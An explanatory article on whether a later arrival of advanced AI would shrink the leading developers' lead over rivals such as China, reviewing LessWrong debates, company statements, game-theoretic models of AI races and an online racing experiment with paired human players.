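# Longer AI Timelines, Shrinking Leads and the Race for Advanced AI

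## The argument and the terms it uses

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe argue that a late arrival would be more dangerous than an early one, because the leading developers' rivals would have more time to catch up. American companies build most of the strongest AI systems, and Chinese companies are their main foreign rivals. A developer that is well ahead has time to stop, test a worrying system and repair it, but one with a rival close behind may judge that it does not.

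Most people who worry about AI assume instead that a later arrival of advanced AI would be better. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, opened by saying that nearly everyone in that community thought an early arrival was bad but hardly anyone had argued the point seriously. The usual case for more time is that safety research builds on earlier results and cannot be hurried much, and that laws and institutions take years to change. People who make that case also respond directly to the worry about competition, arguing that extra years let governments negotiate limits on AI and develop ways to check that everyone follows them.

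### Terms

A *timeline* is the length of time until advanced AI arrives. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forum writers often prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For an argument about leads, the important moment is when systems become dangerous enough for a few more months of care to make a difference, which could be somewhat before or after AGI. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow whether the timeline was long or short.

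The *lead* is the time a rival needs to reach the level that the front-runner has now. People often infer it from compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for instance, puts American compute at ten times China's and treats that as an advantage of about one to two years. The conversion is simple if capability depends on compute alone. When the leader has $R$ times the rival's compute, and the rival's compute grows $g$-fold each year, the rival needs

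$$L = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

years to reach the leader's present level. A tenfold advantage worth one to two years therefore implies compute growing somewhere between threefold and tenfold a year. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same advantage would be worth nearly six years, and even a fourfold advantage would be worth more than three. So a rival can close much of the gap in compute while the lead in months gets longer, which is awkward for anyone who assumes that catching up in hardware and catching up in time are the same thing. The formula leaves out better algorithms, and it leaves out whatever the rival picks up by copying.

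*Spending the lead* means using the time a lead provides for safety work instead of for staying ahead. Suppose the front-runner is twelve months ahead and finds a fault in its newest system that will take nine months to fix. It can fix the fault and still be three months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same repair would leave it seven months behind a rival that kept going. *Parity* means that the lead is too small to matter. How small that is depends on the work needed, since two months is too short for a nine-month repair but enough for a round of tests. In a *multipolar race*, several developers or states compete and none is clearly ahead.

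### How the claim took shape

In November 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked LessWrong readers whether people worried about AI should plan mainly for an early or a late arrival (kokotajlod 2020, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*). One consideration he gave in the discussion was that the longer transformative AI took, the more likely it was to be built in Asia rather than in the West. He was a few acquaintances away from important people at American companies and many more away from their counterparts in China, so he expected to have more influence, and do more good, if AI came soon.

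Another participant doubted the claim about China. He argued that China had only about four times America's population, produced breakthrough research much less often, and did not seem to be catching up in that respect. Kokotajlo replied that building AI would come to resemble building a bigger airport or dam, limited by resources rather than ideas, and that American advances in algorithms would reach China in less than a year on average. Neither of them offered data, though the sceptic said that data could change his mind. According to a separate answer to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, which did not mention China, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build AI if it came later.

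The 2020 discussion was about who builds advanced AI, while the argument about leads is about how much room the leader has for caution. If only that room mattered, a clear Chinese lead would be as good as a clear American one, and parity would be the worst case. People who also fear a Chinese lead are worried about who would control the technology. People often have both worries, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

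In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman set out a two-by-two grid, with timelines short or long and takeoff slow or fast, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Later writers kept returning to that phrase. He gave two reasons for preferring short timelines. They seemed "more amenable to coordination", and they left less of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could apply to AI all at once, making progress jump. The passage does not mention China or a shrinking lead. Defenders of Altman's view supplied the reasoning about coordination. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, worked at the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given moment), and most of their leaders at least acknowledged the danger. Training also took so much compute that outsiders could tell who was doing it. With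 time, more companies would catch up or split off from existing ones, and Chinese developers would join them.

Those defenders conceded that if takeoff were equally slow in both cases, the long timeline would be better, because it adds time beforehand and takes none away afterwards. They favored an early date because they believed it makes a slow takeoff more likely. They also assumed that the companies, being few, would coordinate. OpenAI wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures" and might have to agree to limit the growth of training compute. Its argument for moving early thus depended on developers keeping a promise to slow down later, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to move early anyway.

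*Are short timelines actually bad?*, which discusses a remark by Altman, puts China first among its considerations. Its writer argued that China might have been a bigger player if the boom in language models had come ten years later, and that global coordination is a lot harder than domestic coordination. He thought the United States might have to "shake hands with China eventually", but that it would be better to have as much experience as possible with powerful systems before then, because a year of demonstrating real dangers and trying out remedies teaches far more than a year of theory. He nonetheless said that he would slow AI progress if he could, though he was less sure about stopping it for five years.

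The most useful reply to the post pointed out that the effect of a shorter timeline depends on what one compares it with. To the commenter, the point about China seemed important if the baseline was 30 years but "not so much" if it was 10. This is presumably because a country has time in three decades to build a chip industry, train a generation of engineers and overtake its rivals, whereas a rival several years behind may well still be behind after one. The post and the reply are closer than they look, because their ten-year figures measure different things. The post imagined the language-model boom itself starting in 2033, which would put AGI later still. The commenter offered a judgement without a calculation, but it turns a yes-or-no question into one about how many months of lead are lost for each year of delay.

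One commenter accepted the point about China and added that, by his estimate, American companies then had several years of lead over China, much more than they had over each other. He was therefore more worried about races between companies than between nations. The same exchange contained an early version of the argument's central tradeoff. Someone suggested that a slower takeoff would produce warning incidents, which would improve governance and relieve the pressure to rush. The person who replied thought this effect was real but probably did not outweigh "the downside of more time for competition". He was not confident of this and declined to give his reasons. One participant ended up preferring long timelines with a fast takeoff, the opposite of Altman's quadrant.

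More recent versions of the argument are more complete. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers both halves of it, saying that longer timelines give China more influence and institutions more time to respond. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028 AI leadership* that policy can change the size of the lead. It says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped the evasion of export controls and the copying of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It adds that such a lead would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so these measures would also serve its business.

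### The premises and the reply

In full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The lead shrinks as arrival moves later.
2. A smaller lead at the critical moment means less safety work.
3. What the extra time brings, agreements above all, does not outweigh that loss.

The argument that the lead shrinks over time is strongest if the front-runner has a large lead today that would be gone in ten or twenty years. If the front-runner is only two months ahead, a later date for advanced AI can shorten its lead by at most two months.

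Whether a smaller lead means less safety work depends on how developers use their lead. A lead gives a developer time to take on the "alignment tax", the extra cost and delay of making a system safe, but nothing forces the developer to do so. A company could instead use a comfortable lead to sell more products or get further ahead. Losing that lead would then do little harm to safety, and the argument would fail even if rivals caught up exactly as predicted.

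The weighing in the third premise is easiest to see written out. Let an ordinary month of safety work, well before the danger, be worth $v$, and a month at the critical moment $w$. Suppose that arrival moves $T$ months later, that the leader would have spent its whole lead on safety, and that the delay costs it $\Delta L$ months of that lead. Let $A$ stand for the expected value of any agreements that the delay makes possible. The late arrival is then worse only if

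$$w \, \Delta L > v \, T + A.$$

One participant in the debates of 2023 guessed that most safety work was worth less than a tenth of work done close to the danger. As an illustration, suppose that $w = 10v$ and the delay lasts two years. If the delay shortens the lead by two months, the loss is 20 ordinary months and the gain is 24, so waiting is better even without an agreement. If it shortens the lead by six months, the loss is 60, and agreements would have to make up a shortfall of 36. An agreement that secured four months of care at the critical moment would be enough, as would a one-in-three chance of an agreement that secured a year.

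The case for waiting also assumes that governments need years to reach an agreement that limits AI, because they must first see the danger, then settle terms, and then build verification, the means by which each side checks that the others comply. They will have that time only if advanced AI arrives late, and the delay helps only if they use it. If an agreement holds, every developer has to go slowly, so none needs a lead in order to be careful. A lead gives one developer some months, while a working agreement could give all of them years. Some proposals go as far as a worldwide halt to frontier development until researchers can show that it is safe to resume.

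Those premises can also fail. Governments may let the years pass, or more countries may have a stake by the time talks begin, which makes terms harder to settle. If talks fail, the leader reaches the critical moment with a smaller lead and no agreement. The two sides also mean different things by coordination. Altman means coordination among a few companies that already know each other, which delay may well make harder by adding more companies. The other side means a treaty between governments, which needs more time.

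The argument concerns the date when advanced AI arrives, whether a late arrival comes from technical difficulty or a deliberate choice to go slower. Separating the date from its cause matters because each cause has its own side effects. Forethought expects that if each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, the takeoff will be slower too. Halting training while chips keep improving could make the takeoff faster, by building up the compute overhang that worried Altman. And if one country slows down alone, it directly gives up part of its lead, but that loss comes from acting alone, not from the late date.

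### Between countries and between companies

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "lead" for both the gap between the best American and best Chinese developers and the gap between the top two American developers. The figures in Astral Codex Ten and in Anthropic's statement refer to the gap between countries, as does most discussion of delay and China.

Suppose that the United States is twelve months ahead of China and that its leading company is two months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor. Acting alone, that company can spend two months on safety before the competitor passes it. It can use the other ten months only if its American competitors also stop, either because the government requires it or because the companies agree to. A country can therefore have a long lead while its own companies are in a multipolar race, and in such a race the national lead does not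 make the companies more cautious. The commenter worried about this in 2023, when he estimated that the United States was several years ahead of China and that the gaps among American companies were much smaller.

If advanced AI arrives later, the two gaps could also change in different ways. China might draw closer while one American company pulls away from the others, or the reverse. The premise that a smaller lead means less safety work has to refer to the lead over the nearest competitor. If that competitor is in the same country, giving China a few more years to catch up may have little effect on how much care the front-runner takes.

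## What mathematical models of races say about leads and safety

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when a smaller lead gives developers an incentive to do less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later models of AI races regularly cite, calculates how much care the winner of such a race would take. The report came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and a journal version followed in 2016.

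### A race won by capability or by cutting corners

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

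A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, $1 - e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and let $D$ be the gap between the best team and the second. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by going below $s - D$. An AI built with that little care succeeds with probability $s - D$ at most, so overtaking is worth no more than $s - D$ to the second team. If the second team holds back, the leader succeeds with probability $s$, which the second team values at $s(1 - e)$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

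$$s - D \le s(1-e), \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses $s = \min(1, D/e)$, which is the result in the report.

If enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, and it values a 10% chance of its own success the same as a 50% chance of the leader's. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%.

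A shrinking lead reduces safety only once the gap is smaller than the enmity. At or above that level, the leader is already fully safe. With $e = 0.8$, the gap could fall from 1.5 to 0.8 without affecting safety, but below 0.8, safety falls in proportion to the gap.

A gap of 0.4 means the leader's advantage equals what a team would gain by giving up 0.4 of its precautions, so the gap is not a number of months. If precautions mostly take time, because a team has to hold back a model while it runs tests, a lead in months is the right thing to compare them with. If they mostly use computing power, the right comparison is the leader's advantage in compute, which can shrink even while the lead in months grows.

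### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. The lower $\mu$ is, the more a team can make up for a lack of skill and resources by taking risks. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$. Going from two teams to five halves this gap, so extra competitors make the race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's advantage.

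The report also varies what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases that it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives $s = \mu/(en)$, with a maximum of 1. The report also solves the case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the probability of disaster calculated from the report's formulas when $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

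| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk in this model usually rises when teams have more information about capabilities. But when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and $\mu$ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely beat a large number of competitors.

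The leader's safety depends on its lead only in the last column. A team that does not know it is ahead cannot relax because of its lead or panic when the lead shrinks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals will probably disagree about who is ahead and by how much. The argument about timelines holds only if rivals have at least a rough idea of the gap.

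### What a later arrival would change

The model does not represent calendar time. Each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race ends. A later arrival of advanced AI can matter only by changing the quantities in the formulas, and it could change all of them.

The argument for early arrival focuses on the gap. In this model, it holds only if the delay shrinks the gap and leaves it smaller than the enmity. Enmity must also not fall by as large a proportion, since safety depends on the ratio of the two. In the example above, halving the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. If enmity also fell by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader's safety would return to 0.5. Governments could therefore offset a shrinking lead by using the extra years to build trust, even without a treaty, but they would add to the danger if they quarrelled instead.

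More time could add competitors, or reduce their number if companies merge or fail. It could also raise $\mu$ if Kokotajlo was right that resources would come to matter more than ideas, because a weak team would then gain less from recklessness. In this model, a higher $\mu$ lowers the risk in every case.

The model also leaves out what people learn while they wait. Suppose years of research halved the chance of disaster at every level of precaution. The second team would then be less afraid of disaster and quicker to cut corners. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader could keep only a safety level of 0.2, at which even a rival with no precautions cannot catch it. The risk would be half of 80%, or 40%, which is lower than the 50% the leader would have run with twice the gap and no extra research. How much the research helps in practice is unknown, but a model without it includes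 only the drawbacks of waiting.

A smaller lead might also make it easier for firms to agree to share the profits from AI, because a firm that is far ahead has less to gain from sharing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the Armstrong model with a promise by firms to share extreme profits from AI, whoever earns them. In the model, when no firm is clearly ahead, some version of the promise often makes the race safer without lowering any firm's expected payoff, and in theory it could guarantee full safety. Firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. These benefits depend on the firms keeping their promises after one of them has won.

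### Short races and long races

The length of the race does matter in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses evolutionary game theory to model players who tend to copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. Two developers need $W$ rounds of work to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Taking precautions lowers a safe developer's payoff each round. An unsafe developer avoids this loss and works $k$ times as fast, but it has probability $p$ of losing everything in a disaster of its own, and an inspector may catch it. The faster developer earns a modest benefit $b$ each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize $B$. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

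In a simulated population of 100 players with $B = 10{,}000$, $b = 4$, $k = 1.5$ and a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe developers dominated when the race was short, while safe developers and those who copied their rival took over when it was long. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything a developer earns along the way, so moving fast is the better strategy. In a race of a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round, compared with a benefit of 4, so a developer does better by protecting its steady income.

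For the short race, the authors derive two thresholds. A pair of unsafe developers finishes $k$ times as fast as a safe pair, but each keeps its winnings only with probability $1 - p$. Both are better off safe if $k(1-p) < 1$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

An unsafe developer also beats a safe one outright and takes the whole prize instead of half. Because of that temptation, safe behavior spreads only if the risk is higher still:

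$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3k}.$$

With $k = 1.5$, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but the population becomes unsafe, so regulation would help. Above 78%, the fear of disaster is enough to keep developers careful. Below 33%, developers are collectively better off being unsafe, so regulation would lower welfare, though welfare here is measured by the players' own earnings. In some long races, developers in the model are too cautious, and the paper recommends encouraging risk.

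This need not contradict the argument that a late arrival is more dangerous, even though the longer race is the safer one, because $W$ measures how much work the race takes, not when it ends. If the boom in language models had started ten years later, AGI would also have arrived later, but the race could have been just as short. The model also does not let players be careful for most of a long race and then sprint. Near the end of a million-round race, only a few rounds separate the players from the prize, so their incentives look like those of a short race. The model therefore gives much more reason to expect caution in the early years of a long timeline than when AGI is close.

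Neither developer starts with a lead, and one gets ahead only by being unsafe, so the model does not show how having a lead affects corner-cutting.

### Firms that can slow down

Real developers can pause, resume and react to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, from zero up to a maximum speed of 1. A "safety threshold", the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and fall with its rival's at rate $\beta$, where $\alpha > \beta$.

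Pacing here means advancing at speed $g$ along the threshold. A firm that races gains $1 - g$ more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If both race, their profits grow by only $\alpha - \beta$ for each extra unit of capability, so both racing beats both pacing when the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, and firms will not pace forever at that level. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm loses the full $\alpha$ for each unit of capability it gives up, so it keeps racing unless the hazard is above $(1-g)\alpha$. Between those two values, the firms may settle on either racing or pacing.

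In an example of the middle range, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. One firm starts slightly ahead, exactly on the safety threshold. If it expects the follower to catch up and then keep pace with it, it slows down. If it expects the follower to catch up and keep racing, slowing down for a while earns it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once, so it races. The lead is the same in both cases, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

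The lead also works differently here than in the argument about timelines. When pacing works, the follower always races until it catches up, while the leader holds back. Some leaders first race a little further ahead, then use up their lead by pausing. The firms end up level and stay safe together. But if capability has already gone far beyond the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and bring too much danger and lost growth.

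In the model, the effect of a late AGI arrival depends on its cause, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose that technical obstacles cut the maximum speed of development from 1 to 0.75 while safety work continues at 0.5, and that the hazard stays at 0.9 wherever capability exceeds the threshold. The cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is. If safety research also slowed by a quarter, the cutoffs would fall only to 0.375 and 0.75, and the conclusion would still hold. A late arrival that leaves the speed of development unchanged does not lower the cutoffs.

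Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new systems stay hidden for a time $L$ before release. A firm can then race unseen and gain a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival reacts. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing is sustainable only if $L$ is below a limit. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a racing firm's profits to grow about 2.5-fold while its rival keeps pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable however long the lag is, and below the lower one it is unsustainable even with no lag. Outside evaluators who track a company's internal models would shorten the lag.

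Information therefore has the opposite effect to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. Their teams choose once and cannot respond, so knowing that a rival is close can only frighten them, whereas firms that can respond need to see each other to cooperate. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot restart, shows that cooperation also depends on how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. If they see it immediately, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability equals the hazard. If they learn of it slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

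The outcome also depends on trust, since each firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

### More rivals and a bigger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives goes up. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether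 or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This makes the race more dangerous when there are more than the critical number of firms, but when there are fewer, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk. Restricting compute when there are few firms could therefore make AGI arrive later and be more dangerous, even if nobody's lead changed. This supports the conclusion that a later AGI can be worse, though for a reason unrelated to China catching up.

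Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify these effects. His model covers the takeoff, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

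Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. He calls this the lab's hurdle. If $N$ labs race, it is

$$Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, and $\kappa$ is how strongly a head start improves the odds. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would need a month of delay to remove only $r$. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that it adds, and the rest because labs want to take the prize from each other. With three labs, discounting contributes 0.25% a month, the uncounted danger another 0.5%, and the contest for the prize 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, some 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan reports the following results for the takeoff.

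| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The share of the excess risk due to the prize depends on the order in which he removes the causes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is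 25% instead of 75%, the figures fall to 69% and 20%.

The effect of extra labs also depends on how Gan counts the danger. In the table, the total danger is held fixed, so three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous than two. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Gan's labs start level, so his model has no lead to shrink, but his formula for the odds allows a rough calculation of a lead's effect. For one of three level labs, arriving a month sooner improves its odds enough to raise its expected payoff by about 2.5%. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and an extra month still raises its expected payoff by about 2.1%. The lead would have to reach about 25 months before that figure fell by half. On these numbers, a lead of a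 few months hardly reduces the pressure to go fast, so losing it would add little pressure.

In Gan's model, a rival that is close but still beatable creates more pressure to race than one that copies everything immediately, because the pressure comes from being able to break away. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and racing for the prize would be pointless. Each lab's research would also advance every lab, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan finds that labs would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

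If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that competitors should slow down in response to a firm that can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what they would keep anyway. Rules that require safety work without limiting speed, like the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, leave the incentive to race in place.

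### What the models take for granted

All of these models give the players the same estimate of the danger, but real developers disagree about it a great deal. In the first example, with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken. If the second team believes that skimping is only half as dangerous as the leader thinks, it will take more risks to overtake, and the leader can maintain only 0.4. A leader facing an overconfident rival therefore needs a larger lead to maintain the same safety level. A longer timeline might bring estimates closer together, for instance through accidents, but in these models nobody learns anything about how dangerous AI is.

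The players also care mostly about their own profits or about winning. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms took the rest of society's losses into account, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a government has other reasons to race. It may fear military defeat more than lost sales, and it may have a higher enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, than any company.

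In most of the models, a leader cannot build a lead and then use it for safety work. The teams of Armstrong and colleagues choose only once, and Gan's labs keep the same research share throughout the takeoff, so they cannot race for a year and then devote six months to safety. Gan lists this as a limit of his results, along with his labs' inability to react to an observable lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is the only model in which a leader gets ahead and then pauses, and it does so expecting its rival to join it.

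None of these models was estimated from data on how developers behave. Gan's calibration fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the uncounted danger are then enough to push labs past the speed he assumed. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although those estimates are not for a takeoff at full speed. The equilibria also assume that players work out each other's best replies, and people in experiments may play quite differently.

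## Experiments and war games in which players race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play a race much like the one in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote. They recruited participants online and paired them up, with each playing a company competing with the other's for technological supremacy.

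### A race between paired players

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned a player more points in that round, whatever the other player chose.

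At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk. Both players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Even in the 90% group, players had a strong incentive to play Unsafe. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, playing Unsafe once carries a 10% risk of a setback and gives an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. But if both players always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 7 points each.

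Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in their preregistration that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither of these main hypotheses. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest difference that was just statistically significant. For the 90% group, the equilibrium among the simple strategies they considered is for both players to start Safe and copy each other, which would result in no Unsafe play, compared with the roughly 56% observed.

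### What a lead did to players' choices

The other results are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing their predictions fail. They ran logistic regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. A positive coefficient means that an Unsafe choice is more likely, and a coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds.

The most consistent predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the opponent's last move. The coefficient on the opponent having just played Unsafe was 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the regression that controls for the player's own first-round choice, and 0.640 (p = 0.001) in the one that does not. Either would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

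The evidence on leads is weaker and depends on whether the regression includes the first-round choice. With that choice included, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was enough to lower a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 43% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without it, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

It also depends on what the player had just done. The regressions include an interaction term, an amount added to the effect of the lead if the player's own last choice was Unsafe. This term is 0.466 (p = 0.011) with the first-round choice and 0.448 (p = 0.016) without it. Both are positive and larger than the calming effect, so they cancel it and turn it around. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of one extra step of lead in each situation:

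| Choices in the previous round | With first-round choice | Without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

Only the first row has a published significance test of its own. The pattern suggests that a lead reduced Unsafe play mainly among players who had been playing Safe, and hardly at all if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead and had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again the larger their lead. In the simpler regressions, which have no interaction terms, the coefficient on the lead is positive. It is 0.106 without the first-round choice, which is borderline significant, and 0.065 with it, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overall, players who were ahead did not play more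 safely, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that being ahead reduces Unsafe play.

The rules of the game help explain this. Players could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their opponents, and a one-step lead required two more Unsafe rounds. Leaders had therefore already shown a tendency to play Unsafe, and none had been more careful than their opponents. Leaders also had more accumulated risk and a prize to lose, so they could have had a reason to stop playing Unsafe even if their lead was not secure. For a follower, Unsafe choices had no downside unless that player ended up winning or tying.

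The mixed-effects regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives somewhat different results. The effect of a lead after two Safe choices is similar in size but not quite statistically significant (−0.286, p = 0.064), and the effect of the opponent's last Unsafe choice also falls just short (0.282, p = 0.057). The strongest predictor is the player's own last move, and people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do it again. None of the regressions explains much of the variation from one round to the next. The researchers also warn that their coefficients describe associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

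### What the experiment implies for shrinking leads

The experiment gives some support to the premise that a smaller lead means less safety work, but only if both sides have been careful so far. In that situation, losing one step of lead raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. By the same estimates, an Unsafe choice by the opponent had about the same effect as losing two steps. A Chinese developer that closed the gap with visible precautions might therefore provoke less corner-cutting than one that stayed further behind but skipped them. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

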